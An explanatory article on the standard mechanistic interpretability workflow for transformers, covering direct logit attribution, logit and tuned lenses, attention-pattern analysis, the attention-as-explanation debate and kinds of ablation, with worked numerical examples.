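# The standard interpretability workflow: from attribution and attention analysis to ablation, patching, features and circuit diagrams

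## The task, the parts of a transformer and the order of the steps

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers write a language model's training procedure, but training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights. A finished model may therefore add numbers, recall capital cities or pick the right name in a sentence without anyone knowing how. Researchers reverse-engineer one of these capabilities by finding the parts of the network that produce it and describing, in terms a person can follow, the algorithm those parts carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning compiled machine code back into readable source code.

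The algorithm need not resemble the one a person would use. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network had learned to do this with Fourier transforms, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The review's practical standard for understanding is that knowledge of the mechanism should let people predict the model's behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or reach some other goal, such as controlling it.

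### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). At the output, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

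Between the two ends runs the residual stream: one running vector at each token position, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its output. "Reading" here means multiplying the vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writing" means adding the result of a computation back in. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{l}$ and $m_i^{l}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP, then

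$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}.$$

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Much of the standard workflow depends on this, because an analyst can separate the sum into its terms and examine what each contributed. It also means that a component in layer 2 can pass information directly to one in layer 9. The information stays in the stream unless a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this. Layer normalisation complicates the analysis because it rescales the vector before each layer reads it and again before the unembedding. The vector can still be decomposed into a sum, but the scale of each term depends on the whole vector.

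Attention heads move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that has served as the field's usual test subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each performs two computations that an analyst can study separately. In the query-key computation, the head multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ sets the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights for each position sum to one. In the output-value computation, the head multiplies the vector at $j$ by two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds the result to position $i$ in proportion to the weight:

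$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The query-key computation determines which positions a head reads from, and the output-value computation determines what it writes based on them. Neither can be inferred from the other. For example, a head may attend strongly to a name and write a vector that makes that name *less* likely as the next token.

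Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads.

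The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce values for a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to each value and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analysed because they had had much less success with them than with attention, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

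A head in a later layer can build on the output of an earlier one, and the first well-understood transformer circuit (a group of connected components that does an identifiable job) depends on this. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each position information about the token just before it, so the position of "urs" now holds the information that "D" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head forms its query from the current "D" and matches it against keys built from that copied information. It finds the best match at "urs", attends there and raises the logit of "urs" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, as expected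 if one head must feed another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then defined the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by a test that applies to a model of any size. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They argued that such heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, from removing the heads, but mostly correlational evidence in large models.

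### From a capability to a measurable task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) replaced a claim too vague to investigate, "the model keeps track of who did what to whom", with a specific task that later studies have copied many times. The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", and the chosen wrong answer is "John". The team could generate as many examples as it liked by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, so the next-token logit scored the whole name rather than only its first fragment.

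The metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities, so a logit difference of 3.56 means that the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's general tendency to predict a person's name at that point. The metric therefore suits a study of how the model chooses between the two names, but it doesn't measure how the model comes to predict a name at all. Other metrics can lead to other circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced a program that searches for circuits, reports that the output of such programs is very sensitive to the choice of metric.

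Before looking inside the model, the analyst checks that it performs the task. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples, with the correct name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also spreads probability over many other continuations. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that circuit analysis requires high performance, because researchers can only study a mechanism that is reliably present. This is a good rule for choosing a first project, but a low score does not prove that the mechanism is missing. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces errors on a balanced-parentheses task to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model.

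Most of the methods also need a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original only in the respect under study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) follows the usual practice of making the smallest change that removes the deciding cue while keeping the number of tokens the same. The prompts need equal lengths because the methods swap activations (the intermediate values a network computes on a given input) position by position. If the counterfactual had one extra token, the analyst would paste the activation for "gave" into the position for "John".

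Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The sentence stays grammatical but no longer has a single right answer. One could also change only the final name, so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes correct. Both designs are reasonable, but they expose different components. With three unrelated names, nothing repeats, so a comparison with the original picks up any component that responds to a repeated name. In the swapped version, a name still repeats. A component that signals only that *some* name occurred twice has the same activation on both prompts, so the comparison misses it even though the model may rely on it. A circuit therefore always depends on the counterfactual used to find it. For scores to be comparable, a benchmark has to fix how prompts are paired, as in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP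 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition in locating circuits.

### Circuits and the order of the steps

Researchers describe the model as a graph and look for a circuit within it. A node is a component of the model, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, defines an edge as a connection along which the output of one component becomes part of the input of another. Since every component takes as input the sum of what came before, edges can join layers that are far apart. A circuit is a subgraph that, its discoverers claim, carries out a given behaviour. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the model. GPT-2 small has 156 nodes if each head and each MLP layer counts once, and many more if the analyst counts the same head separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues did.

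In an older definition, the nodes are features instead of components. A feature is a property of the input that a person can recognise and that the model encodes in its activations, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers can test the claim that a subgraph is the circuit for a task by measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when everything else is ablated. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with an uninformative value. For each measurement, *Failure by Interference* runs the circuit and the full model on the original prompt, and adds a run on the counterfactual prompt for comparison.

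The usual sequence of methods took shape in 2021 and 2022. The two papers led by Elhage and Olsson, both from the AI company Anthropic, treated the residual stream as a sum, distinguished reading from writing, and tested for one kind of head across 34 models. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Redwood Research, then combined observation and intervention on a natural-language task and proposed criteria for judging the resulting circuit. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, built the open-source library TransformerLens, which made these experiments easy to run. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe its main mechanism, a system of hooks that lets a researcher save, alter, delete or replace an activation while the model is running.

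| Step | What the analyst does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Writes prompts, counterfactuals and a metric, and checks performance | Does the model do this at all? |
| Direct logit attribution | Splits the final logits into the amount each component wrote | Which components write the answer? |
| Attention patterns | Inspects the weights with which heads read from earlier positions | Where do those heads read? |
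| Ablation | Replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value | What does the model lose without it? |
| Activation and path patching | Swaps activations between the original and the counterfactual prompt | Which activations carry the deciding information, and by what route? |
| Feature decomposition | Splits activations into features with an auxiliary network | What does that information stand for? |
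| Circuit diagram | Draws the nodes and edges found so far | What algorithm do the parts carry out together? |
| Testing | Runs the circuit without the rest of the model | Does the diagram account for the behaviour? |

Observation comes early because it takes little compute. A single run of the model yields every component's direct contribution and every attention pattern, while ablating components one at a time takes a new run for each. But attribution without an intervention gives only correlational evidence, as Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *MURANO*. Their software for interpretability experiments groups the work into loading, recording, attributing, intervening and evaluating, and users can skip or repeat any of these phases.

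In practice, analysts often return to earlier steps. When Makou and colleagues repeated part of the name study, the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the correct name had the strongest individual effects under patching. But ablating all three together barely changed the logit difference, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. After a result like that, the analyst goes back to look for other components that do the same job or take it over.

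Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering more abstractly, as a cycle of decomposition (breaking the network into parts), description (forming hypotheses about what the parts do) and validation (testing the hypotheses). When a hypothesis fails, the researcher revises either the description or the decomposition. The steps in the table fit this scheme only loosely, because they start from a behaviour rather than from the network, and they include ablation and patching twice, first to find the parts worth describing and then to check the description.

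The larger difference is in how the network is divided into parts. An analyst who follows the table starts with heads and MLP layers because the architecture supplies them, and turns to features later, if at all. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a poor way to divide a network, because individual heads, like individual neurons, often do several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. On their view, when a circuit of heads fails its tests, the choice of heads as units may be wrong as well as the explanation of what they do.

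## Observation: direct contributions to the output and attention patterns

Analysts usually begin with direct contributions to the output, because these can be computed for MLP layers and the embedding as well as for attention heads. They then look at attention patterns.

### Direct logit attribution

To split the final logits by component, direct logit attribution starts from the residual stream as a sum, as Elhage and colleagues described it: $x = c_1 + \dots + c_n$, with the embedding counted as one of the components. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and applies a learned gain and bias. The analyst can fold the mean subtraction and the gain into the unembedding matrix, because both are linear. The bias adds a constant that is the same for every prompt. That leaves the division by $\sigma$,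 which depends on all the components at once. The analyst records its value on the actual run and then treats it as a fixed number. If $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names, then

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c_k}{\sigma} + \text{constant}.$$

Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. Suppose a model's residual stream has four dimensions, with $u_{\text{Mary}} = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. Their difference is $d = (1, -1, 0, 0)$. If we ignore gain and bias, four components might contribute as follows.

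| Component | Output | Dot product with $d$ | Divided by $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (3, −2, 0, −1) | 5 | +2.5 |
| Head B | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | −2 | −1.0 |
| MLP | (0, −1, 0, 1) | 1 | +0.5 |
| Sum | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | +2.0 |

A logit difference of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John". Head A provides most of this difference, and head B reduces it. The third entry of head B's output raises both names' logits equally, so it doesn't affect the difference.

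The contributions add up exactly to the model's output, but subtracting one does not give the output the model would produce without that component. If head B wrote nothing, the sum would be (3, −3, 1, −1), with a standard deviation of about 2.24 instead of 2. The logit difference would then be 2.68, whereas subtracting head B's contribution from the total gives 3. This discrepancy comes from the normalisation alone and does not include any changes in the outputs of later components.

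The analyst can also divide an MLP layer's contribution by neuron and a head's contribution by source token, since a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions.

Direct attribution can trace errors as well as correct answers. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined how GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym. Three heads were mainly responsible, including head 10.10 (layer 10, head 10). A program then searched for acronyms that the model gets wrong, and the errors were concentrated where the third letter should be A or S. Direct attribution on those prompts showed that head 10.10, which the model relies on for the task, was also the largest source of the errors.

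### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The result is a guess at the next token after layer 5, say, or layer 8. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero:

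$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{l}).$$

For a pair of tokens, the lens therefore gives a running total of the direct contributions up to layer $l$, except that it recomputes $\sigma$ at each layer. Suppose the two heads in the example share a layer and the MLP comes after them. With the frozen scale, the running total after the heads is 0 + 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The lens gives 1.41 because it uses the scale at that point.

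On GPT-2, the guesses approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. On other models the lens is much less reliable. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some tokens. Averaged over a body of text, its distribution differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

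One cause is that the vectors added by later layers do not average to zero, so replacing them with zero gives the unembedding an input unlike any it normally receives. Another is that a model may represent the same information in different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x^{l}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x^{l} + b_l).$$

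Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained only these additions to make the lens's output at each layer match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target was the model's own prediction, whether or not it was correct, training did not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacked. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

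A tuned lens can still mislead an analyst about when the model reaches its answer. If the lens predicts the answer correctly at layer 8, that layer holds enough information to predict it, but the model may not use that information until later, if at all. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most influenced the lens and removing them from the model's activations. This tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. The lens and the model therefore rely on many of the same directions, although this doesn't validate any single lens prediction.

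### Indirect effects and erased writes

Direct attribution counts only what reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream. The previous-token head in the induction circuit can therefore score close to zero even though the circuit depends on it, because the head's output need not point towards any particular next token.

A high score can also be misleading, because a later layer may erase what a component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small transformer with four layers of eight heads. To follow a head's output through the network, they measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$ with the projection ratio

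$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

They took $b$ to be the output of head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2) and $a$ to be the residual stream at successive depths. The ratio stayed close to 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output. They then subtracted L0H2's output from the input to these heads' value computation, leaving everything else unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2 to 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to L0H2's output.

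In direct attribution, a writer and its erasers show up as large contributions of opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues looked for prompts where this would mislead an analyst. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to direct attribution, L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when the team replaced the head's input with unrelated text from 300 samples, its apparent support for "bottom" stayed the same. The head wrote in much the same direction whatever the text, and that direction happened to align with the unembedding vector of "bottom". Three other prompts, with the answers "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code, gave the same result. By comparison, the contributions of four other heads with high scores changed greatly when the input changed.

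The total over all components is still correct in such a case. The error comes from reading one component's share as its effect. In the worked example, head B's −1.0 could mean that it pushes against "Mary" independently of head A, or that it removes part of what head A wrote. Its projection ratio on head A is −4/14, or about −0.29, which is consistent with both. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant bias like L0H2's averages out, and adding activation patching to capture indirect effects. They studied one head in one small model, and it is still unknown how common such erasure is in larger models.

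### Reading attention patterns

An attention pattern is a triangular table of weights, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a line just below the diagonal, and a head that attends to names produces a bright column at each name.

The attention weight alone does not show how much information a head moves, because a large weight on a short vector contributes little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector that the head adds. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a comma whose transformed vector has length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a name whose transformed vector has length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Length does not capture direction, so for a head that writes to the output, the analyst also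 projects the weighted vector onto the difference between the unembedding vectors. This shows how much each source token raised or lowered the logit difference.

Each row must sum to one, so a head always has to attend to something. When a head's function doesn't apply to a piece of text, it often puts most of its weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. If the vector it copies from there is short, the head adds almost nothing to the stream. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) drop the first position and rescale the other weights to sum to one. This makes the pattern easier to read, but it can exaggerate a weak signal. For example, a head that puts 95% of its weight on the first token, 4% on a name and 1% elsewhere will seem to put 80% on the name after rescaling.

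The prefix-matching test for induction heads uses repeated random tokens so that the head cannot rely on grammar or meaning. If 50 random tokens are followed by the same 50 again, an induction head at position 70 should attend to position 21, and its score is its average attention weight on such positions. A head that always attended 49 positions back would score just as well, so the length of the repeated string should be varied to distinguish the two.

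A test with random tokens only detects literal repetition. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining a head's behaviour over a large body of ordinary text, and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They found that early induction heads mostly copy exact tokens, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched the vowel sounds at the ends of the two lines, then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a token. A score based on repeated tokens would not detect this, because "gleam" had not occurred earlier.

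### Whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before circuit analysis of transformers began. They commonly highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice mainly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. In these models, a single attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

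Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when the word is left out. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews from IMDb and between 0.08 and 0.13 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network, which processed each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer in the first network caused the lower correlations. It mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so the weight on a vector is not a weight on that word alone.

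They then changed the attention weights and held the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely altered the output, even when most of the weight had been on one word. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For one hostile film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

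Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, ignoring the parameters that normally compute them, so no trained model had produced those weights. A classifier that turns about 179 word vectors into a single number can also give the same answer with many different weightings. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own on binary classification tasks.

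"Attention is not not Explanation" reports a test in which the network had to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell by less than 0.01, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. The paper also reports retraining the network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset). They varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that "Attention is not Explanation" reported for those patients less surprising.

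They also passed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped this network. The table gives its F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
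| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fourth test, in which they trained a whole network to reproduce the original's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original's as possible. This worked, though the resulting weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had constructed separately for each text. On IMDb, one such network scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. But on three of the four datasets, the adversarial weights helped the simple network much less than the original weights did.

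The two sets of results are compatible. Learned attention carries information about which words matter for a task, but a high weight on a word does not establish that the prediction depended on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives a reasonable account of a decision, from a faithful one, which describes the process that produced it. They concede that their adversarial networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) examined whether attention helps users. They chose tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and concluded from experiments with people that it still failed to increase users' trust in and reliance on a model.

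Circuit analysis needs faithful explanations. Jain and Wallace's concern about mixed information applies more strongly to transformers. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head in the last layer reads vectors that eleven earlier layers have already altered. Circuit analysts therefore take an attention weight to show only which position's vector a head read, and they use other evidence to determine what that vector contained.

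### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows where a head reads without showing what drew it there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer this by breaking up the attention score, the number that softmax turns into a weight. Apart from a constant scale, the score between a reading position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The team used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits an activation into a few active features, to write each vector as a sum of feature directions $v_f$ multiplied by activation strengths $a_f$. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

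$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{f,\,g} a_f^{(i)}\, a_g^{(j)}\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Ranking the terms by size shows which feature at the reading position matched which feature at the earlier position. Earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, treated attention patterns as fixed and left this step unexplained.

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the team suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names at "Sally", but only in the key input of the heads involved, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead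 of "Sally". When the team also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, the intervention needed fewer than half as many heads. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later heads make up for the suppressed ones.

In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The team found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set that does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the right colour first and compare it with the one in the question, but saw no clear signs of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' query input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model first computed the answer.

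The decomposition explains the score but not how positions compete for attention. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other position scores 0, but a weight of 0.05 if it scores 6. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at all positions by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys align. In large language models, it identifies subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, the model's record of which items in a text belong together.

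### Making attention sparse after training

Even a good explanation of each weight is hard to use when hundreds of weights matter. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model itself by giving every pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that a gate opens depends on the match between query and key. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight, so a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while aiming to keep the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates grows while the loss is under the limit and shrinks when the loss exceeds it.

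With this method, GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. Gated weights do not have to sum to one, so a head that has nothing to contribute can close all its gates instead of attending to the first token. When the task was to copy a string of letters, far fewer heads than in the original model accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, and those heads showed the stripe typical of induction. Across tasks, Draye and colleagues report circuits with up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges.

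These circuits belong to the retrained model, which may use a different algorithm from the original even though its loss is nearly the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial networks show that two networks can match in their predictions while attending differently. The method is most useful to someone who can deploy the sparse model in place of the original. For an existing model, a sparse circuit is a hint about what to look for.

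### From a pattern to a role

Analysts often name a head after what it does on the prompts they studied, but it may behave differently on other text. Earlier work had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of general text, it gave the previous token the highest attention weight in only 42% of cases.

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated things. Earlier research had identified it as one of the heads that track line width, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the pieces of long words that the tokeniser has split, and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tested each year, the head attended strongly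 only up to 1986.

Sometimes the tokens don't show what a head is responding to. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, another head in the same model attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an earlier "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was in a different country. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended most strongly from the country to the foreign city. This pattern was hard to see in ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think it is only part of what the head does.

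A head's attention pattern and its direct contribution to the output can suggest what the head does. If a head attends from the last position to "Mary" and its output raises the logit of "Mary", a reasonable hypothesis is that it copies names. Wang and colleagues called such heads name movers. Neither measurement shows that the model needs the head to get the answer right.

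## Ablation: removing a component

Unlike direct attribution, ablation also captures a component's indirect effects, because later layers compute on the altered residual stream. Those layers always receive some vector from the component, so removing the component means replacing its output with another vector, and the choice of replacement can determine the result.

### Four kinds of replacement

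Let $c(p)$ be a component's output on prompt $p$, and let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be a sample of prompts for the task.

| Ablation | Replacement for $c(p)$ | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt | Nothing |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n c(p_n)$ | Differences between prompts | The average output |
| Resample | $c(p')$, with $p'$ drawn at random | Information about this prompt | An output of realistic size, with information about another prompt |
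| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does least damage | Differences between prompts | Whatever constant suits the other components best |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. If $M(p)$ is the intact model's output, $M(p; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs, then

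$$a^* = \arg\min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M(p_n; a),\, M(p_n)\big).$$

None of the four replacements depends on the current prompt. Replacement from a matched counterfactual prompt differs because it keeps whatever the two prompts share. A mean also keeps whatever its prompts share. For example, if every sentence in the average is about Mary and John giving each other drinks, with one name always repeated, the mean still carries the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over versions of their prompts that used three unrelated names.

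### A nearly constant component

Suppose a head writes a number close to 10 on every prompt. A later neuron adds this number to a signal from other components and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The neuron's output is the logit difference.

| Prompt | Head | Signal from elsewhere | Intact | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | −7 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
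| 2 | 9.9 | −6 | 3.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | −8 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | −5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 10.0 | −6.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The head looks indispensable under zero ablation but irrelevant under mean ablation. The neuron needs the constant that the head supplies, but the head's output barely changes from prompt to prompt. The information that distinguishes prompt 3 from prompt 4 comes from elsewhere, and zero ablation destroys it too by switching the neuron off.

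On ordinary text, the neuron's input never falls below 2. Zero ablation lowers it to between −8 and −5. Training fits the later layers to the activations that real text produces, so it doesn't constrain how they respond to such an input. The other methods can cause the same problem less severely. If a head writes +3 for one answer and −3 for the other, mean ablation replaces its output with 0, a value it never produces. Resampling inserts a real output, but it may put a vector computed from "Anna" among others computed from "Mary".

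Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one such disturbance in Pythia-160M, the shrinking of the residual stream when a head is ablated. On the tokens to which the head contributed most, the stream shrank in about 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed during the run. Zero ablation is still used for a quick first ranking, and Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to score the 16 heads of a particle-physics transformer before tracing the connections between them by path patching.

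### What a drop in performance shows

If performance falls, the component mattered under this replacement. Li and Janson separate two reasons for the fall. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later components would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute itself, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or contradict the remaining activations. In the worked example, the harm from zero ablation is almost entirely spoofing.

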